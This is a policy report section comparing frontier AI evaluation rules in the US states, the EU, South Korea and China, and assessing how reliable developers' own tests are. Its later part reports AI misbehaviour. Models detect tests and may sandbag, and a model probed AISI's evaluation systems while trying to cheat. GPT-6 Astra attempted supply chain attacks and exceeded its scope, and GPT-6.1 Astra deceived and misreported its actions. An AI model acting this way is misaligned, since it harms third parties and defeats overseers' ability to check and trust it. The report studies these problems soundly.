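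Developers assess their own models and file the results with a regulator, as in Europe, but the act gives less detail about what to assess. Schwab and colleagues found that it names no area of catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. They classified its concerns as general risk, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, though a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI, which was out for consultation in summer 2026, may partly fill the gap.

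The survey contradicts itself on whether Korean law also requires developers to have their models evaluated. Its findings list Article 30 as one of only two binding evaluation duties on model developers, while its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The abstract seems closer to the truth, because Article 30 mainly provides government support for safety certification and calls for operators of high-impact AI to try to get certified. The survey used AI-assisted translation for the Korean texts, which may have contributed to the contradiction.

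The maximum fine under South Korea's act is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and it applies to three failures: not telling users that they are dealing with AI, not appointing a domestic representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment could be fined only after it also disobeyed such an order. Before the act took effect, the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The act is formally binding, but a large foreign developer has little to fear from it so far.

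### China's approval of public services

China's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before the launch of any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilize people. In practice, this includes most chatbots open to the public. The measures do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

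The company does the first round of testing itself or through an outside body. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

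The company then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the national office completes the registration. The process is formally a filing rather than a license, but in practice it is pre-clearance, because launching a public chatbot without a completed registration breaks the rules.

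China's pre-clearance, however, is for content. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. The Chinese standard's tests do not measure whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen or could evade its developer's control. Levy and Perl also argue that no major framework, including China's, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. China's refusal rates for forbidden content come fairly close to such a definition. Neither the EU nor the American states have set a comparable number for catastrophic risk.

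China's rules may change. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement leaves open who would run the tests and whether the existing approval process would cover dangerous capabilities.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

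Most governments have no frontier developer at home, and Schwab and colleagues studied the rules such governments have made. They covered the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Australia, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They deliberately excluded the United States and China, as well as defense and national security rules.

Five researchers read the original legal texts between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They coded individual provisions rather than whole laws, in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule in an area, to distinguish this from areas nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

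The team found 101 relevant instruments, but only 22 percent of their provisions were legally binding. Sixteen jurisdictions had a total of 136 provisions on evaluation. Ninety provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the instrument offered a choice. Only six of the 136 were in binding law, so most of the 90 self-assessment provisions describe what governments recommend, plan or propose.

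The survey found that only two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, have binding, economy-wide rules in force that require the companies building models to assess risks. The EU's rules also cover France and Germany, but the other sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed have no such rules in force. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with mandatory duties, but none has passed. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. The UK's institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

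One of the six binding provisions does involve government approval. The AI Office itself assesses certain systems built on general-purpose models before they reach the market. This requirement depends on the system's intended use, not on whether the underlying model has dangerous capabilities.

The team counted each section of a legal text as one entry, so a long guideline can count for more than a short statute. The sample was not random, and the team acknowledges that drawing the categories partly from the EU's own act makes the EU look more complete. These limitations don't affect the finding that binding duties on developers exist in very few places.

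### How far "prevailing" holds

| Jurisdiction | Does the binding rule target catastrophic risk? | Who tests the model? | Must the state approve first? | Can the state stop a model under these rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Developer | No | No express power |
| European Union | Yes, among other risks | Developer, with outside evaluators in many cases under the code | No | Yes, after release |
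| South Korea | Only as part of general safety | Developer | No | Ministry can order a violation to stop |
| China | No, mainly content | Developer, then officials | Yes, for public services | Yes, before and after launch |

Every binding rule that addresses catastrophic risk from AI models lets the developer run or commission the tests and decide whether to release the model. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have such rules, and South Korea does too if its general safety duties count. This pattern does not extend to governments in general, because most have no binding rule on the subject.

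European and Korean developers file more with the authorities than they have to show the public, so "disclosure" there is partly disclosure to regulators. The EU fits the pattern even less closely because it combines what this report calls self-assessment with a power to block models, which the Commission has not yet used.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so the largest American developers assess themselves under both European and Californian law. Chinese developers also assess themselves when they sell in Europe, but at home they need official acceptance before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

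China is the strongest counterexample, since almost all of the most capable models come from there and the United States. Its rules disprove the general claim that governments do not require approval before release. They do not contradict the narrower claim about catastrophic risk, because a model could pass the Chinese tests and still pose such a risk. If the legislation announced in November adds tests for weapons or loss of control to the existing filing, China would test models for catastrophic risk before approving their release, without building a new approval system.

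## Why did legislators leave the evaluations to developers?

None of the frontier AI bills that legislators in California, New York or Illinois sent to a governor would have required government approval before a model's release. Even California's S.B. 1047, which went much further than the laws that followed, left the testing and the first decision on release to the developer. After the governor vetoed it, legislators dropped its legal standard for acceptable risk, the courts' power to stop a release and, except in Illinois, the outside audit. Their stated reasons explain only part of these choices.

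### S.B. 1047 and its veto

S.B. 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

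An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could have had to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz thought the policy requirements mostly meant that a developer had to have a policy, tell the state what it was, and follow it. That summary understates the ban on unreasonable risk, but it is fair in suggesting that developers would have done the evaluations themselves.

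Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to be based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that companies must adopt safety protocols.

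None of these objections concerns who should evaluate a model. The first two also apply to S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because it too covers only very large models and takes no more account of how people use them. Perhaps he thought that mistakes about scope matter less in a law that mainly requires developers to provide information, in which case he was troubled more by how heavy the duties were. He did warn in his message against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and he began his case by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

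### The reasons for trusting developers

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to oversee an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but S.B. 53's author drew on its principle of "trust but verify". In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote applied the same principle to carrying out S.B. 53. The two reports are not independent, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first, helped write the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and one of the second report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

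Both reports start from the developers' expertise. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier companies have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. This supports self-assessment only if companies also report what they know, and much of the California Report is about industries that didn't. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but they conclude that someone independent has to verify company claims. They also write that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology's risks.

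A company's expertise is a good reason to have it run the tests, or at least help with them. But that expertise doesn't show that the company should decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack other people ought to bear, because that isn't a technical question.

Another reason for caution about government standards is that the tests are immature. Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc", and they cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so results may understate the danger. A legislature that fixed a pass mark today might well choose one that measures the wrong thing, whereas a company can change its tests in a week. But the company relies on the same weak tests when it decides to release a model, so the argument works only if bad tests do more harm when regulators use them than when developers do. Anyone who thinks a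 mistaken release would do far more harm than a mistaken delay could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty.

Bommasani and colleagues agree with Ziosi that early policy choices last, but their main example is one of doing too little. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small, trusted community, and academics were pressing for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The security weaknesses remained when the network became commercial, and by then they were much harder to remove.

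The fear of entrenching mistakes favors disclosure only if a disclosure law is easier to replace or revise than a stricter one. S.B. 53 does provide for some revision, since California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. But a light law can also become entrenched, especially if Congress adopts it as a national standard and overrides anything stronger. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this happened with tobacco, when weaker federal rules displaced more assertive state efforts.

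The best stated reason is that disclosure can produce evidence for later rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of S.B. 53's sponsors, called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). By this reasoning, disclosure can be worthwhile even if it never stops a dangerous release, provided that companies disclose things officials do not already know, officials use them, and harms grow slowly enough for the law to catch up. The last condition is the most doubtful. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and they warn that the chance to set up effective rules may not last.

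The wish for evidence can explain why California chose disclosure, but not why legislators removed several provisions that would have produced useful evidence. The July 2025 draft of S.B. 53 would have made companies report thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks, but a September amendment limited this to thefts that cause injury or death. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies existential risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" in itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommended defining reportable events narrowly at first, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. But they also recommended third-party assessment, and legislators dropped the audits.

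### Lobbying in California

According to the committee's analysis of S.B. 53, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped audits, reduced the fines, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

It is harder to establish who asked for which changes. The bill changed on August 29, 2025 in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, and again on September 5. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the Public Press asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

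The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be only a paperwork error. Their objection to exempting small companies echoed Newsom's veto message.

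Developers disagreed about both bills. In letters of August 2024, OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047, while Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, endorsed it. Anthropic was the only large developer to support S.B. 53 publicly. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political action committee to resist regulation.

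The opposition to S.B. 1047 had also been broad, with 165 companies and organizations registered against it. None of this proves that lobbying caused the veto or any particular amendment. California also had a large economic interest in keeping the industry satisfied. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, reported that the industry could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030.

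### New York's rewrite and the federal threat

New York's RAISE Act lost some provisions before the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the first version required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, said existing labor law already covered most or all of the whistleblower cases.

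The bigger changes came afterwards, because New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", which rewrite a bill after the governor signs it. This gave opponents another six months. The industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had failed to stop the bill in the legislature. Technology groups then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

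In December, Hochul returned the bill with its text crossed out and replaced by a nearly word-for-word copy of S.B. 53, according to sources cited in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect reported that technology interests favoring this language had held fundraisers for her in the preceding weeks. The bill's other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, later told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

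Legislators would not accept the full replacement, and they won some concessions after an initial stalemate, according to City & State (2025). The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a dedicated state office. Hochul's stated objection was that the original duties were too vague. This had some merit, because a company could not easily predict what a court would consider an "unreasonable" risk. The amendments removed that standard, though Hochul could have answered her objection by defining it more precisely.

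The federal government was also threatening state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. But the week of Hochul's rewrite, President Trump announced an order to create "One Rulebook" for AI, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The order, which he signed on December 11, required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the order's targets.

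An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make a strict one more expensive to defend. The order cannot explain California's choice, because Newsom had already signed S.B. 53 in September. In New York, it may have made it safer to copy an existing state law, though Hochul presented her signature as defiance, writing that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

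### Staff, jurisdiction and free speech

States also had practical reasons to avoid judging models themselves. Several commenters on a draft of the California Report doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. A state office needs far fewer specialists to receive reports than to test models. However, legislators can help states build that expertise. S.B. 1047 would have created a specialist board, and New York will charge large developers fees to pay for its new office.

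A state's legal reach is harder to extend. Courts read the US Constitution as limiting state laws that burden trade between states, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. A state that blocked a model could affect its release across the country. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit could help the law survive a dormant commerce clause challenge.

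Approval rules might also conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that a licensing rule for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. A developer that publishes its model weights could make a similar argument, though the argument looks weaker for a company that keeps the weights and sells access to the model.

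This worry may have had little influence on the legislators. Newsom's veto message does not mention it, and Bommasani and colleagues discuss the First Amendment as a limit on disclosure, because a reporting duty can compel speech. They advise that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. That is a reason to require companies to report what they do and what their tests found, roughly as S.B. 53 does.

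### A floor or a ceiling

Disclosure placed a fairly small burden on the leading developers. Anthropic told the committee that S.B. 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and would keep companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. For advocates of stricter rules, the bill gave voluntary promises legal force and produced material for later laws. Wiener could assure a Republican senator who worried about innovation that the bill was "very light touch". It passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. In New York, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the "patchwork" of state rules.

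The two sides could agree partly because they expected the agreement to lead to different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that S.B. 53 "does a little, not enough". An anonymous source told Transformer that the law "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it "the ceiling". Gounardes's announcement of the RAISE Act, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), also uses the word "floor". Companies that wanted a single national rule had more reason to treat disclosure as a settlement, and some people had already suggested S.B. 53 as the federal standard.

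California has since started to build on it, adopting a framework in September 2026 for independent organizations that can test frontier models before release (Albergotti, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, 2026). Companies can choose whether to use these organizations. Moses also describes a September 18 order in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors placed inside companies, and emergency shutdown. Lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

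On December 7, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analyzed S.B. 53, introduced A.B. 1 to strengthen that law. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the bill brings the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another bill introduced that day, S.B. 27, would let the state limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and potentially how fast they advance their models' capabilities. Mowshowitz also supports S.B. 27, but says he would not have a year earlier.

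## How reliable are developers' evaluations of their own models?

Rules that rely on developers' own tests work only as well as those tests do. The evidence on the tests' reliability is mixed. Companies' written standards are vague, and revisions have weakened more of their commitments than they have strengthened. On cyberattack capability, though, outside testers have largely agreed with the developers, and in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release because of its own tests.

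A self-assessment can fail in four ways, any of which could happen at the company with the pathogen filter. The company's threshold may be too low, if a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests still lets too many through. Its test may be weak, perhaps because the testers write clumsier requests than a real attacker would. Its managers may interpret the result with bias and decide that 97 percent is close enough to 99. Or it may report selectively, publishing the 97 percent result but not a second test in which the filter did much worse. An auditor who checks compliance with the company's framework might find the missing test, but would have no reason to object to the 99 percent threshold.

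### Thresholds

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The team, from the research organization SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Scores could range from 0 percent for a criterion the framework did not mention to 100 percent for one it addressed in an exemplary way. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

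| Company | Overall score | Strongest dimension | Weakest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analyzing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analyzing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analyzing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
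| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analyzing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analyzing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analyzing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analyzing risks (5%) |
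| Median | 18% | Treating risks (21%) | Identifying risks (16%) |

These scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use.

The study graded documents, so a careful company that writes little would do badly. It also checked whether a framework covered a topic, so a company could earn a good mark for a threshold that was far too high. The rankings depend on what the graders count. Two other ratings, which also consider factors such as research and model documentation, put Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The gaps that nearly all twelve companies share are therefore better evidence than any one company's rank.

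Several of those gaps concern thresholds. No company stated how likely a severe harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on them. The imaginary company's 99 percent figure for its filter is more precise than any such commitment Stelling and colleagues found.

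A few companies did put numbers on the size of the harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The American state laws set their thresholds for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An accident could therefore be catastrophic in law but far too small to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. Companies may since have written separate documents to satisfy the statutes, as Anthropic did in December 2025.

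Some thresholds also depended on what competitors did. Meta's applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals go ahead. That is a fair defense of the individual company, but it also supports having someone outside the companies set a common threshold.

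Companies have also changed their thresholds. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frameworks by seven developers. About 300 of them changed in a way that mattered, and in 75 percent of those cases the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to slightly under half. Still, companies often removed specific numbers. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

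### Weak tests and evaluation awareness

A capability test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If testers fail to get a model to break into a network, they may not have tried hard enough. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for explaining why its elicitation methods were thorough enough, but gave five companies zero. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less for committing to test at regular intervals.

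A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that the model might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it would in real use. Either way, the developer gets a reassuring result that does not predict what the model will do after release.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) looked for this awareness in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They also correctly classified existing safety evaluations, so the model apparently represents those as artificial too. The experiment shows that the model represents the difference internally, but not whether this changes its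 behavior.

Other researchers have seen models mention that they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalled first seeing this arise spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. The talk's summary gives a later rate of 20.6 percent. Counts of such mentions probably underestimate how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize one without mentioning it.

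Evaluation awareness weakens government tests as well, since a model can behave well for an official as easily as for its developer. Governments may even be at a disadvantage, because one way to check for the problem requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has and outsiders often lack. Evaluators used this method on Claude Mythos Preview, altering the model's internal activity during a test to see whether its behavior changed. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access, outside evaluators, including governments, may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Evaluation awareness is therefore a good reason to doubt a developer's reassuring results, but not to prefer a government's unless the government gets the same access.

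The problem is smaller for tests that a model passes. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected that the network was fake.

Government laboratories also make ordinary mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

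Even a good test's results may no longer apply once the company changes the system. An online model's name refers to a whole service, including the weights, instructions, filters and hardware, and the company can change any of these without changing the name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a configuration label that OpenAI supplies through its programming interface. They collected 69,600 observations of six named models over two months and found that none of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough configuration. Many of the changes may have had nothing to do with safety, but an outsider who tested a model in March could not easily tell whether the results still applied in May.

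### Who interprets the results

Direct evidence of biased interpretation is scarcer, because companies seldom publish their internal arguments about borderline results. Their frameworks do show who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders could accept remaining risks and decide without the company's safety advisory group, although the board could reverse their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its framework made the decision. According to Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks provided for no internal audit, and no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Under most of these frameworks, people with a commercial interest in the release could therefore decide a borderline case with little independent challenge.

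Developers may still judge their own models' safety well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that they have only weak incentives to mislead, because S.B. 53 creates a written record that regulators can later use against them. This seems right about outright lies but is less convincing about optimism, since a developer can honestly conclude that an ambiguous result falls short of "meaningful uplift".

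In at least one case, a company responded to this ambiguity with caution. OpenAI's framework gives a model a "Critical" cyber rating only if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out this level, and it expanded its safeguard testing before it had a firm answer.

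### What companies report

The state laws leave developers especially free in their reports on internal use. Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to fill this gap. They recommend that a company report separately on AI models that misbehave on their own and on employees who misuse them, and cover the means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving model, the evidence would include:

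- how much it contributes to the company's research;
- how it acts in "honeypot" tests, which tempt it to break the rules;
- which internal systems it has permission to use.

Neither S.B. 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires any of this. Both laws leave "significant discretion" over what goes into the reports, according to the guide, so a company could probably comply with a much less detailed summary than the one the guide describes.

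The summaries are also normally due every three months, so a model could go from first internal use to launch between two filings. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. The guide therefore recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

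Public reporting is uneven as well. Developers publish reports about their models, called system cards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods. Some analyses have found that the quality of this reporting has declined. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August. S.B. 53 would now require a transparency report, but it would not have required xAI to keep the thresholds.

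Zhu also checked whether companies told readers what they had changed in their frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with some account of the changes. These accounts omitted 30 percent of the material changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. Readers could not identify the change from the accounts for 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones.

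A company can explain its main decision openly and still leave readers unaware of other changes. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an example of more transparent change, because the company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in the same revision and found that Anthropic's account did not identify 27 of them.

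Zhu's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and they often disagreed about whether an account had disclosed a change fully or only in part. But the checks changed the rates by only a few points, and weakenings remained in the majority. The five revisions since S.B. 53 took effect were no clearer than the three before it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law. S.B. 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list each altered commitment.

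Selective reporting can affect outside tests too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that when evaluators work inside a company, some exit clauses would let the developer block publication of adverse findings. The testing organization METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and let it publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

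### Developer and outside findings on the same models

The best check on a developer's evaluation is an outsider's evaluation of the same model. For cyberattacks, several now exist.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and tests by the British government's AISI supported that judgment. AISI ran the model ten times against a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten runs, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish a simulation of this kind. Because AISI tests models from several companies, it can compare them on one scale, which a company testing only its own models cannot do.

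OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model had a perfect score on the public ExploitBench benchmark and had found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found a large increase in ability. On easy challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for Astra, and on hard ones it rose from 17 to 39 percent. The average on a separate suite, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27 to 59 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category, so the results confirm a large increase in ability but leave open whether "Critical" is the right rating.

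This broad agreement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI can measure cyber capability. It is weaker evidence that the company interprets its results without bias, because the suspected bias is towards understating danger, and here OpenAI had reported a danger. A high rating may also help to advertise a model. A more revealing comparison would give outsiders the same access as the developer to a model that the developer had judged safe.

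The findings on the model's conduct are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and praised the model in its announcement for respecting the limits of its tasks. Gooding reports that the model attempted supply chain attacks on the maintainers of open-source software during testing, and that it exceeded its assigned scope in independent tests. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on, so this was a serious kind of overreach. Both findings could be true, since a model can behave better than its predecessor and still behave badly. Outsiders found a problem that OpenAI had played down in its announcement, though that does not prove the company had missed it. The independent tests also pointed to gaps in monitoring, but OpenAI had disclosed a similar weakness in its system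 card, which counts against the idea that it publishes only good news.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected to offer it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The company dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to report accurately what it had done.

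This case supports self-assessment more strongly than any other. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, apparently without an order from any authority. The tests also detected deceptive behavior, so evaluation awareness had not made them useless.

However, the public learned of the decision from The Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. The American state laws require a transparency report when a company releases a model, so they don't require one for a cancelled model.

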